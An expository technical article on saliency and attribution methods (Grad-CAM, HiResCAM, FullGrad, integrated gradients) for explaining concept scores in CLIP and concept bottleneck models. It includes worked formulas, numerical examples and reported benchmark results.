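# Saliency and attribution methods for explaining concept representations in vision-language models

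## What a saliency map shows, and what counts as a concept in a vision-language model

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that shows how important each location is to a chosen output of a machine-learning model. When a classifier labels a photograph "oriole", a saliency map for that label marks the parts that the "oriole" score depended on. The number the map is meant to explain, here the "oriole" score, is called the target score. An attribution method is any procedure that divides a model's output among its inputs or internal parts, and a saliency map is the usual way to display the result when the input is a picture.

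Researchers built the early saliency methods for classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models relate images to text, so a user can ask for a map of almost anything a phrase can describe, including parts and textures such as "striped wing". Researchers call these concepts, but they also use the word for several quite different objects inside a model, and a map of one need not resemble a map of another.

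### Gradients and contributions

A gradient is the rate at which a score changes for a small change in an input. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, the gradient at that pixel is 2. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned these numbers into a picture. They began with a linear model, $S(I) = w^T I + b$, where the size of each entry of $w$ gives the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to one particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

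$$S(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

For each pixel, their map shows the largest absolute value of $w$ across the three colour channels. A small change to a bright pixel would therefore change the score a lot.

That is a sensitivity, which differs from a contribution. In the linear model, pixel $i$ has sensitivity $w_i$ but adds $w_i x_i$ to the score, so a pixel with value zero adds nothing, however large its weight. Methods for measuring contributions are often designed to satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions account exactly for the target score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write it as $\sum_i a_i = f(x)$, or as $\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(\hat{x})$ when the method compares the image with a baseline $\hat{x}$ such as a black picture. They point out that infinitely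 many sets of attributions satisfy completeness, because there are as many unknowns as input features and only one prediction to constrain them, so two complete maps of the same model and photograph can disagree.

Perturbation methods alter the image and record how the score changes. They need no gradients, so they work even on a model whose internals are inaccessible. An early example is the occlusion analysis in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which covers one portion of the image at a time and records the classifier's output. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, list LIME, SHAP and RISE as the popular methods of this type. LIME hides random sets of image segments and fits a small linear model to the resulting scores. SHAP averages the effect of adding a segment over many combinations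 of the others, and RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the score of the masked image. These methods often require hundreds or thousands of runs of the model instead of one backward pass. Masked images are also unusual inputs, and Wang and colleagues warn that a drop in the score may come from the damage to the image as much as from the loss of the covered feature.

### How networks keep track of position

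A convolutional network applies small filters at every position of the image and stores each filter's responses in a grid called a feature map, which is one channel of the layer's output. Later layers apply their filters to earlier feature maps, and the maps usually become coarser and more numerous. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, ends with 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Each cell corresponds to an approximate location in the image, and Grad-CAM and related methods build their saliency maps from these grids instead of from single pixels.

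A cell's position in a feature map is only a rough guide to which part of the image its information comes from. The cell's receptive field is the region of the image that can influence it, and *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) notes that in networks such as ResNet-50 this region covers most or all of the image. A cell over a bird's wing may therefore carry information about the head.

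The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into $N = HW/P^2$ squares of $P \times P$ pixels. A 224 × 224 image cut into 16-pixel squares, for example, gives 196 of them. A linear map turns each square into a vector, the patch token, and the model adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the square's place in the sequence. The sequence also includes a class token, an extra vector that doesn't correspond to any square. In each layer, attention gives every token a weighted average of vectors computed from all the tokens, with weights that depend on how well the tokens match. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model takes its representation of the image from the class token.

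In a convolutional network, locality is built into every layer. In a vision transformer, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues stress, attention spans the whole image, and the model has to learn the spatial relations between patches from data. Each patch token starts out representing one exact region of the image, but by the final layer it may hold information from anywhere in the image, so its original position is no longer a reliable guide to where its information came from.

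### CLIP and the CLIP score

Most of the work on concept maps uses CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors (embeddings) in the same space. Radford and colleagues trained five versions with a convolutional network as the image encoder and three with a vision transformer.

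The training task is matching. Given a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss rewards a high cosine similarity for the $N$ real pairs and a low one for the $N^2 - N$ mismatched ones, with $N = 32{,}768$. The CLIP score of an image $I$ and a text $T$ is this same cosine similarity:

$$S(I,T) = \frac{M_{\text{img}}(I) \cdot M_{\text{text}}(T)}{\lVert M_{\text{img}}(I)\rVert \, \lVert M_{\text{text}}(T)\rVert}$$

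To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user embeds the names of the candidate classes and picks the one with the highest score. Radford and colleagues interpret the text encoder as a generator of classifier weights, so the embedding of "oriole" serves as the weight vector of a linear "oriole" classifier, and the embedding of "striped wing" does the same for a "striped wing" classifier. CLIP handles classes and concepts in the same way, and they differ only in the text the user enters.

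The loss also compares whole images with whole texts, so it does not directly reward the model for basing its "striped wing" score on the wing. If birds with striped wings tend to appear among reeds, and captions mention the wings, the model can learn to use the reeds to help match images with captions.

### Three things called a concept representation

A photograph shows a bird on a branch, with pale bars across its wing. In a vision-language model that processes this photograph, at least three things described in the literature could represent the concept "striped wing".

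The simplest representation of a concept is a text embedding. The user passes the words "striped wing" through CLIP's text encoder and obtains one vector, which stays the same for every photograph. The CLIP score between that vector and the embedding of the bird photograph is a natural target score. This method requires no setup or labelled images, but the vector reflects whatever meaning CLIP learned for the phrase from its 400 million training captions.

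A concept vector is a direction in a layer's activation space, learned from images instead of words. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the standard method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They collected examples of a concept (30 images from a search engine in some experiments) and a set of random images, ran both sets through the network, and trained a linear classifier to separate their activations at a chosen layer. The concept vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points toward the concept examples. To test whether a concept mattered to a class, such as stripes to "zebra", they computed the directional derivative $\nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$, where $f(x)$ are the layer's activations for image $x$ and $h$ computes the class score from them. A positive value means that moving the activations slightly toward "striped" raises the zebra score.

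The result is one number per image, with no location. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents this as the method's attraction, since pixel maps leave questions like "Which concept mattered more?" unanswered. But locating the stripes requires a different target score, such as how much the photograph's activations point along $v$.

The recipe always returns a vector, even for a meaningless set of examples. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep only concepts whose effect is consistent. Consistency does not guarantee that the vector means what its name suggests. When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector learned from photographs of CEOs, the top three were pinstripes, because the vector had encoded what CEOs wear. Similarly, a "striped wing" vector trained to distinguish striped-winged birds from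 random photographs could mean little more than "bird", which is a reason to use plain-winged birds as the counterexamples.

The third candidate is a unit in a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first scores a list of named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ maps the image to concept scores and $f$ maps the scores to a label. Their bird model distinguished 200 species using 112 binary attributes that describe features such as wing colour and beak shape. In such a model, "striped wing" would be one unit with its own output, trained to match human labels. A user can overwrite that output and see the predicted species change.

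These categories overlap in practice. Labelling concepts is expensive, so many recent bottleneck models use CLIP scores as their units. For example, an image's similarity to the text embedding of "striped wing" becomes one entry in the bottleneck. A saliency map for that unit is then a map of the CLIP score, and any faults in the score carry over to the map.

### Faithfulness and localization

Suppose a map for "striped wing" highlights the bird's head. Whether that makes the map bad depends on what the model did.

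Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model computed, whether or not a person would mark the same regions. Localization is how much the map overlaps the object or part that people have outlined. A well-known classifier, which Wang and colleagues mention, told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. For that model, a map of "wolf" that marks the snow is faithful but localizes badly. A map that covers the animal would localize well but hide the model's reliance on snow, which is the fault the user most needs to know about.

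In bird models, a concept score can also depend on a different body part from the one the concept names. Saralajew and colleagues built bottleneck models that compute each concept score from one small image patch of known size, so they could trace the patch behind a score without an attribution method. For wing, body and tail concepts, the models often relied on patches showing the head. A saliency map for "striped wing" that peaks on the head would be correct for such a model.

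Much of this comes from the labels. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same concept labels by majority vote, so a bird can be labeled as having a striped wing even when its wing is out of view. A model can then predict the wing label by identifying the species from the head. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species-wide labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, whereas the original bottleneck models matched the species-wide labels about 97% of the time. Some of that gap is noise, because a single crowd worker annotated each photograph, but Saralajew and colleagues argue that accuracy far above 82% requires cues to the species. The head patches support this fairly directly.

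Ordinary models are harder to judge. Saralajew and colleagues cite earlier saliency maps, by Margeloiu and colleagues, in which the region highlighted for a concept such as wing pattern covers the whole bird. The model may have used the whole bird, or the map may have been too coarse to show that it relied on a smaller part. When the model's receptive fields span the photograph, we cannot tell which from the map alone.

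*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) makes a common argument for bottleneck models, that explanations built into a model, as in concept bottlenecks, are more faithful than those added after training, which may not follow the model's true rationale. This seems right for the step from concepts to class in a strict bottleneck, where the class score has no other input. It does not apply to the step from pixels to concepts, which a concept map is supposed to explain.

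### From a class to a concept

The calculus is mostly the same for explaining a concept as for explaining a class. CLIP's encoders and the cosine similarity are differentiable, so the score for "striped wing" has a gradient, just as the score for "oriole" does.

A conventional classifier has one output per label, which serves as the target score for a saliency map. A concept has no such output unless the model has a trained concept bottleneck, so someone has to define the score by choosing either a phrase or example images and a layer. Each choice gives a different score and possibly a different map for the same concept, such as "striped wing".

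Concepts also tend to be parts of the class they help to predict, as Kazmierczak and colleagues observe of most bottleneck models. A striped wing nearly always belongs to a bird, so a model can use the rest of the bird as evidence and predict the concept accurately without relying much on the wing. A saliency map spread over the whole bird would be reasonable for the class "bird", but for "striped wing" it would not show whether the model represents the concept at all.

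A class map usually explains a label that the model has predicted; Simonyan and colleagues, for example, drew their maps for the highest-scoring class. A bottleneck model, however, scores every concept on its list for every image, including absent ones. On a photograph of a plain-winged bird, a "striped wing" map rescaled for display will normally still have a brightest spot. If the score is also high, the map can be mistaken for evidence of stripes, a problem known in the literature as concept hallucination.

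## Computing a gradient-based map: Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and FullGrad

Grad-CAM (2016), FullGrad (2019) and HiResCAM (2020) were all designed for convolutional classifiers. They are still current. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) presents Grad-CAM in its original form, and *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on mapping missing and conflicting evidence in an image, discusses Grad-CAM and FullGrad.

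All three methods multiply gradients by quantities inside the network, but at different layers. Grad-CAM also averages the gradients before multiplying, which can make a location that lowered the target score appear bright in the map. The formulas below are for a class score, as in the original papers, but a concept score can replace it.

### CAM

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both generalize Class Activation Mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues published in 2016. CAM was designed for networks that average each feature map from the last convolutional layer over all its positions (global average pooling), then use a single linear layer to turn the averages into class scores.

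Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of positions, and $w^c_k$ the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out the constant bias, the score is

$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \underbrace{\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}}_{\text{CAM map}}$$

The second form only reorders the sums, but it gives one number per position, and this grid of numbers is the CAM map. Suppose the class "oriole" has weight 2 on a channel that responds to orange plumage and weight −1 on a channel that responds to grey feathers. A cell with activations 3 and 1 has the value 2·3 − 1·1 = 5. The average over all cells is the class score, so the map satisfies completeness.

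CAM works only on networks whose final layers have a particular structure. VGG-16, a standard network of the time, has several fully connected layers after its convolutions, so a user has to rebuild and retrain it before drawing a CAM map. The map then explains the retrained network, which is slightly less accurate than the original. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) reports that this conversion raises classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%.

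### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues removed the restriction by replacing the weight $w^c_k$ with an average gradient, which any differentiable network can supply. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, together with the target score $y^c$. For a class, this is the score before the softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities.
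2. Backpropagate from $y^c$ to the feature maps, which gives a gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ for every channel and position.
3. Average each channel's gradients over all positions to get one weight per channel:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Add up the feature maps with these weights and set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU:

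$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

The result has the same resolution as the feature maps, which is 14 × 14 for VGG-16, so the user enlarges it to cover the image. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to features such as object parts and still preserve spatial information. Localization became progressively worse as they moved to earlier layers.

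The final ReLU removes negative cells, which usually belong to other things in the picture, according to Selvaraju and colleagues. Without the ReLU, their error at locating ImageNet objects rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. The discarded cells can still be informative. Selvaraju and colleagues flipped the sign of the gradient to draw a second map of the regions that count against the target. A user could use such a map to see which parts of a photograph count against "striped wing".

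The four steps do not require $y^c$ to be a class score. Selvaraju and colleagues also explained the log-probability of a whole caption and the answers of a visual question-answering model. When the model was asked about the colour of a fire hydrant, the map for "red" marked the red lower part and the map for "yellow" marked the yellow cap. To explain a concept, the user replaces $y^c$ with the CLIP score or the output of a bottleneck unit and changes nothing else.

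To test localization, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the cells above 15% of the Grad-CAM map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. The box or the predicted class was wrong for 56.51% of ImageNet images, compared with 61.12% for plain gradients and 57.20% for CAM. CAM had a slightly lower error when any of the network's top five classes could count as correct (45.14% against 46.41%), so Grad-CAM and CAM are about equal on this test.

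The Grad-CAM paper tested faithfulness by covering patches of each image and recording how far the model's score fell. The rank correlation between these drops and the Grad-CAM map, averaged over 2,510 images, was 0.254, compared with 0.208 for CAM. Grad-CAM did better than the older methods, but its correlation is still weak, and covering patches is itself an imperfect measure of which regions the model uses.

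A more persuasive argument for Grad-CAM is that it helped find a bias in a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. A coarse map was enough to show this because a face and a stethoscope are far apart in the picture. In the training set, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy rose to 90%.

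A 14 × 14 map may be too coarse for a concept like "striped wing". Selvaraju and colleagues offer a sharper alternative, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation, an older method that passes only positive gradients back to the pixels. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the result for "tiger cat" highlighted the cat's stripes, which they took as a sign that stripes matter to the class. A later measurement of guided backpropagation, described below, makes that conclusion doubtful.

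### HiResCAM

Averaging the gradient over positions treats a channel as if it meant the same thing everywhere in the image. If the gradient is positive on the left and negative on the right, the average hides the difference. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed multiplying the gradient and the feature map cell by cell and only then adding up the channels:

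$$H^c = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

Here $\odot$ means that each entry of one grid multiplies the entry at the same position in the other.

Take a network whose last convolutional layer has a single channel with four cells, followed by one linear layer with no bias. Suppose the activations and the gradient of the target score are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

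The mean gradient is $(-1+3+2+0)/4 = 1$, so the Grad-CAM map is 1 times $A$, and its brightest cell is the top left. HiResCAM gives

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entries of $H$ sum to 2, which is the score. The top-left cell, which Grad-CAM highlights, lowered the score by 4. Grad-CAM also faintly marks the bottom-right cell, where the gradient is zero and the activation did not affect the score.

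In this network, the HiResCAM map matches the score by construction. Draelos and Carin prove the same for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. The score of such a network is

$$y^c = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij} + b^c$$

with a separate weight for every channel and position. The gradient of a linear function is its weights, so $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij} = w^{c,k}_{ij}$, and each cell of the HiResCAM map is $\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij}$. These are the same products that the network adds up to get its score. A positive cell raised the score by exactly its value, and the whole map sums to $y^c - b^c$. Grad-CAM would average the weights $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ over all positions first, and the network never computes with that average.

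The proof covers the last convolutional layer of a network with a single fully connected layer after it. Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for HiResCAM or Grad-CAM when more layers follow, as in VGG-16. They also knew of no gradient method that offered both such a guarantee and target-specific maps for every architecture.

HiResCAM's guarantee also applies to cells of the feature map, which the user then has to enlarge and lay over the photograph. Draelos and Carin consider this acceptable because convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. But with receptive fields as wide as ResNet-50's, a positive cell over the wing does not prove that the evidence came from the wing.

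For many networks, the choice between the methods makes no difference. If the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, as ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets do, each position of a channel contributes equally to the average. Its gradient is therefore the same everywhere:

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

Averaging identical gradients changes nothing, so Grad-CAM (before its ReLU) and HiResCAM both equal the CAM map divided by $Z$. Rescaling the map for display removes this constant. At the last layer of an unmodified ResNet-50, all three methods therefore produce the same picture.

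### Which maps people prefer

To see the methods differ, Draelos and Carin had to remove the pooling step from ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. They retrained these variants on PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset of photographs with 20 outlined object classes, and evaluated them on its 1,449 validation images. They then measured how far each map was from the locations the network had used, given by the products of weights and activations in its last layer.

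The distance for HiResCAM was zero for every class, as the proof guarantees. The distance for Grad-CAM was never zero. On the ResNet variant it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes, and airplanes and birds had the largest distances on both networks. These distances are hard to interpret on their own, but they show that the averaging step changes the maps of trained networks as well as those of contrived examples.

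Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the outlined objects slightly more than HiResCAM's did. Draelos and Carin measured overlap with intersection-over-union, the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the area covered by either. Over all classes, Grad-CAM scored 31.8% and HiResCAM 29.1% on the ResNet variant, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet variant. This metric measures localization, not faithfulness, and Draelos and Carin argue that it should never be used to decide which explanation is correct. They think Grad-CAM scores higher because its maps spread beyond the regions the network used and so cover more of the object.

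Crowd workers also compared 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps, with five workers per pair and 3,750 answers in all. They more often judged the Grad-CAM map smoother for all 20 classes, bigger for 16, and more focused on the object for 18. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%. So people tend to prefer Grad-CAM maps, even though these depart from the model's computation.

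Viewers' impressions of a map don't always agree with the object outlines. For birds, viewers chose the Grad-CAM map as more focused in 61% of answers and the HiResCAM map in 26%, although the HiResCAM maps from the same network overlapped the birds slightly better (30.9% against 29.4%). That a concept map "looks right" is therefore weak evidence, and it is weaker still for parts of objects, such as a wing, because the viewer already knows where the part is.

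The extra spread can also mislead. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which the HiResCAM map for a lung abnormality highlights the lungs, while the Grad-CAM map for the same network and scan highlights the heart and body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map would conclude that the network had learned something irrelevant.

### FullGrad

HiResCAM accounts for the score using one layer's activations, while *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) accounts for it using the whole network, starting from the pixels.

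They begin with a network that uses only ReLU units and has no biases, the constants that a unit adds to its weighted inputs. If every pixel value in the image $x$ doubles, so does every activation, and so does the score. In general $f(kx) = k f(x)$ for any positive $k$. Now increase the pixel values by a tiny fraction $\epsilon$. The score becomes $f(x) + \epsilon f(x)$ by this rule. By the definition of the gradient, it also becomes $f(x) + \epsilon \, \nabla_x f(x)^T x$. The two expressions must agree, so

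$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)^T x$$

Multiplying each pixel by its gradient and summing therefore recovers the score exactly. Real networks do have biases, and these break the rule. The remedy is to treat each bias as the weight of an additional input that always equals 1. The rule then holds for the enlarged set of inputs, and the result is

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)^T x + \nabla_b f(x)^T b$$

where $b$ lists all the biases in the network. Srinivas and Fleuret call the pair of input-gradients and bias-gradients (each bias times its gradient) the full-gradients. The biases include hidden ones, such as the running averages in batch normalization layers, which they found were often much larger than the explicit ones.

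A small function from the paper shows why the attribution should include the biases. Let $f(x) = a - \mathrm{ReLU}(b - x)$ with $a = b = 1$. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, but the gradient with respect to $x$ is zero, so a map of the input alone would leave the output unexplained. The full-gradients assign 1 to $a$ and 0 to $b$. At $x = 0.5$, the input contributes 0.5, $a$ contributes 1 and $b$ contributes −1, and these again sum to the output, 0.5.

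The same identity applies to the case that HiResCAM's proof leaves out, where several ReLU layers follow the last convolution. Those layers form a ReLU network whose input is the feature maps, so the HiResCAM map sums to the score minus the bias-gradients of those layers. If the bias-gradients are small, the map still accounts for most of the score. But a cell's value can no longer be interpreted independently of the other cells, because they affect which ReLU units are active and therefore the cell's gradient. Removing the cell does not necessarily change the score by the cell's value.

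### Why no saliency map has both completeness and weak dependence

Srinivas and Fleuret included the biases because they had found a limit on what an ordinary saliency map can do. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of possible images into regions and computes $w^T x + b$ in each, with $w$ and $b$ constant within a region.

Weak dependence on inputs means that the map is the same for all images in a region where the network applies the same linear function. The plain gradient has this property. Completeness, in the paper's general form, means that the score can be computed from the map and the image together. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that in general no saliency map has both properties, although each seems reasonable to ask for.

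The proof works by counting parameters. For an image with $D$ pixel values, the linear function in a region has $D + 1$ parameters, the $D$ weights and the bias, but a saliency map has only $D$ numbers. If the map depends only on the parameters, two different linear functions must share a map (barring artificial schemes that pack two numbers into one). The two functions give different scores to some image in the region, so the map and that image are not enough to determine the score. The problem doesn't arise in networks without biases, whose linear functions have only $D$ parameters.

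Integrated gradients, a popular method from 2017, has completeness and pays for it in the way the theorem predicts. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, moves in a straight line to the actual image $x$ and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

Srinivas and Fleuret apply it with baseline $(0,0)$ to a function of two inputs. The function equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, $3x_1 + x_2$ when both exceed 1, and 0 otherwise.

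At $(4,4)$, a quarter of the path lies in the lower region and three quarters in the upper one. The attribution to $x_1$ is $4(0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 3) = 10$, and the attribution to $x_2$ is $4(0.25 \times 3 + 0.75 \times 1) = 6$. They sum to 16, the function's value there. At $(1.5, 1.5)$, two thirds of the path lies in the lower region, and the attributions are $(2.5, 3.5)$, which sum to the function's value of 6. So $x_1$ ranks higher at the first point and $x_2$ at the second, although the function is $3x_1 + x_2$ at both and is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$.

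The reversal is arguably correct, because integrated gradients measures how the score built up from the baseline (contribution), not how it would respond to a small change in the current input (sensitivity). A user who wants to know what the "striped wing" score depends on still has to choose between contribution and sensitivity, and then choose a baseline.

### From the decomposition to the picture

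The theorem doesn't apply to full-gradients because they contain more numbers than a map does. To show them as a picture, Srinivas and Fleuret have to compress them into a map, and the theorem applies to that map.

In a convolutional layer, each channel uses the same bias at every position, but the gradient differs by position. So each channel has a bias-gradient grid that can be laid over the image. The FullGrad map adds these grids for every channel $k$ of every convolutional layer $l$:

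$$S(x) = \psi\big(\nabla_x f(x) \odot x\big) + \sum_{l}\sum_{k} \psi\big(f^b_{l,k}(x)\big)$$

where $f^b_{l,k}$ is the bias-gradient grid and $\psi$ is a processing step. It takes absolute values, rescales each grid to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image. Without $\psi$, the sum over all positions would be the exact score of a fully convolutional network. With $\psi$, it isn't.

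Suppose a grid has −4 and 6, the numbers from the earlier example, in its top row and zeros below. Taking absolute values and rescaling turns the top row into 0.67 and 1, so the cell that lowered the score becomes the second brightest. If another channel's only non-zero entry is 0.01, at the bottom left, rescaling turns that into 1 as well, and a contribution of 0.01 is then as bright as a contribution of 6 in the combined map.

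Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that the FullGrad map is approximate. They kept the processing because it gave the sharpest maps, by letting each channel "vote independently" on where the important regions are. The map also leaves out the biases of any fully connected layers, since these have no spatial position. Completeness therefore holds for the full-gradients but not for the FullGrad map.

Two tests still supported the FullGrad map. In the first, Srinivas and Fleuret blackened the pixels ranked least important in each method's map and measured how much the top class score of a VGG-16 network changed on ImageNet. They had first tried removing the most important pixels, but several methods did no better than random removal, probably because scattered black pixels disrupt the network's predictions wherever they fall. Removing the pixels ranked lowest by FullGrad changed the score less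 than doing so with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, plain gradients or SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

The second test removed the pixels ranked most important from every image in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, and retrained the classifier on what remained. Accuracy fell most when the test used FullGrad's ranking. Retraining has its own weakness, because the new network can learn from cues that the original did not use.

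The paper shows both of these results as curves. It gives numbers for two further tests on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The first uses the map to choose which pixels to erase so that an 8 becomes a 3, and a larger change in the log-odds is better. The second again removes unimportant pixels, and a smaller change in the output is better.

| Method | Change in log-odds, 8 to 3 | Output change, half of pixels removed | Output change, 90% removed |
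|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.41 | 0.82 | 1.12 |
| Plain gradient | 11.92 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| FullGrad, absolute values | 8.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| FullGrad, signs kept | 12.93 | 0.19 | 0.63 |

Keeping the signs helps with the digit change but hurts with the pixel removal. The standard deviations in the digit test are around 20 for every method except random choice, so the order there is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because turning an 8 into a 3 requires knowing which strokes favour 8 over 3, and absolute values remove that information. The sign is irrelevant for finding pixels that don't matter.

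### Does the map change with the target?

Choosing between concepts is more like the digit test. If the model uses different evidence for "striped wing" and "red beak", a user who asks about both on the same photograph needs two different maps.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, observed that FullGrad, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and gradient times input all give similar maps whichever class is being explained. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, a paper on concept bottleneck models with a built-in map for each concept, make the same criticism and describe FullGrad's results as "roughly identical". *Visualizing Uncertainty* describes FullGrad as concerned with the input image "rather than the output class". FullGrad's formula does differentiate one chosen output, so this description is strictly wrong about the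 method, but it is closer to the truth about the maps.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, measured the effect on a VGG-16 network. They used a check from *There and Back Again* (2020) that correlates the map for the network's highest-scoring class with the map for its lowest-scoring class. A high correlation means that the map barely depends on the class being explained.

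They also used a pointing game on photographs with several kinds of object. A map scores a hit if its brightest point falls on the target object. The restricted version uses the top class's map for every object in the photograph, so a method whose map changes with the target should do much worse than in the unrestricted version.

| Method | Correlation, most and least likely class | Pointing game | Restricted game |
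|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.03 | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM, absolute values | 0.69 | 60.4% | 58.1% |
| FullGrad | 0.48 | 58.4% | 50.5% |

Reusing one map costs Grad-CAM 25 points and FullGrad 8. "Roughly identical" is therefore too strong, since a correlation of 0.48 allows real differences, but FullGrad still responds far less to the target than Grad-CAM does. Its maps also changed less than they should have when Khakzar and colleagues randomized the network's weights.

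The middle row suggests that discarding signs is the cause. Khakzar and colleagues changed only one thing in Grad-CAM, taking absolute values before summing the channels, and the correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.69. When signs are kept, a channel that responds to dogs counts against "cat" and cancels out. Taking absolute values makes everything the network responds to add brightness, so the map becomes an outline of whatever stands out in the picture.

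Ordinary benchmarks can miss this fault. When Selvaraju and colleagues tried absolute gradients in Grad-CAM four years earlier, localization error on ImageNet fell slightly, from 59.65% to 58.19%. They warned that this test is weak evidence that a map can tell classes apart, because most ImageNet images contain only one. The same warning applies to FullGrad's success in the pixel-removal test on ImageNet, because Srinivas and Fleuret measured only the most confident class.

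Khakzar and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 for guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation gives Guided Grad-CAM its fine detail, so the stripes in the "tiger cat" picture would probably appear for any target whose coarse map covers the cat. They could easily mislead someone studying how a model represents "striped".

These measurements compare classes, and the problem is likely to be worse for concepts. The most and least likely classes are about as different as two targets can be, whereas "striped wing" and "red beak" belong to the same bird, and their scores often rise and fall together. Benou and Riklin Raviv's bird model has 370 concepts, and if a method highlights the whole bird for nearly all of them, a user can't tell whether the model distinguishes them. Similar maps can be accurate, because a model that infers both attributes from the species uses the same evidence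 for both. But the user needs a method that gives different maps when the evidence differs.

### Choosing a method

If the target is a linear function of averaged feature maps, the CAM-family methods produce equivalent maps, so the choice between them doesn't matter. Besides class scores of this form, such targets include a bottleneck unit directly on the pooled features of a ResNet and the projection of those features onto a concept vector. If a single linear layer follows the feature maps without pooling, HiResCAM is the better choice because it reproduces the layer's computation exactly, while Grad-CAM does not. Draelos and Carin recommend using only these two kinds of network in sensitive applications.

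The CLIP score belongs to neither kind. It divides by the length of the image embedding, so it isn't a linear function of the features even where the layers below it are. There is no proof for HiResCAM in this case, and the evidence on networks with more than one final layer favours Grad-CAM, if only because more people have tested it on them. The localization and target-sensitivity results above come from VGG-16, while Draelos and Carin's experiments on photographs used networks with a single final layer. Both maps use the same gradients, so one backward pass is enough to compute them. Where they disagree, the gradient varies across the image within some channels, and a bright cell in the Grad-CAM map may have lowered the score.

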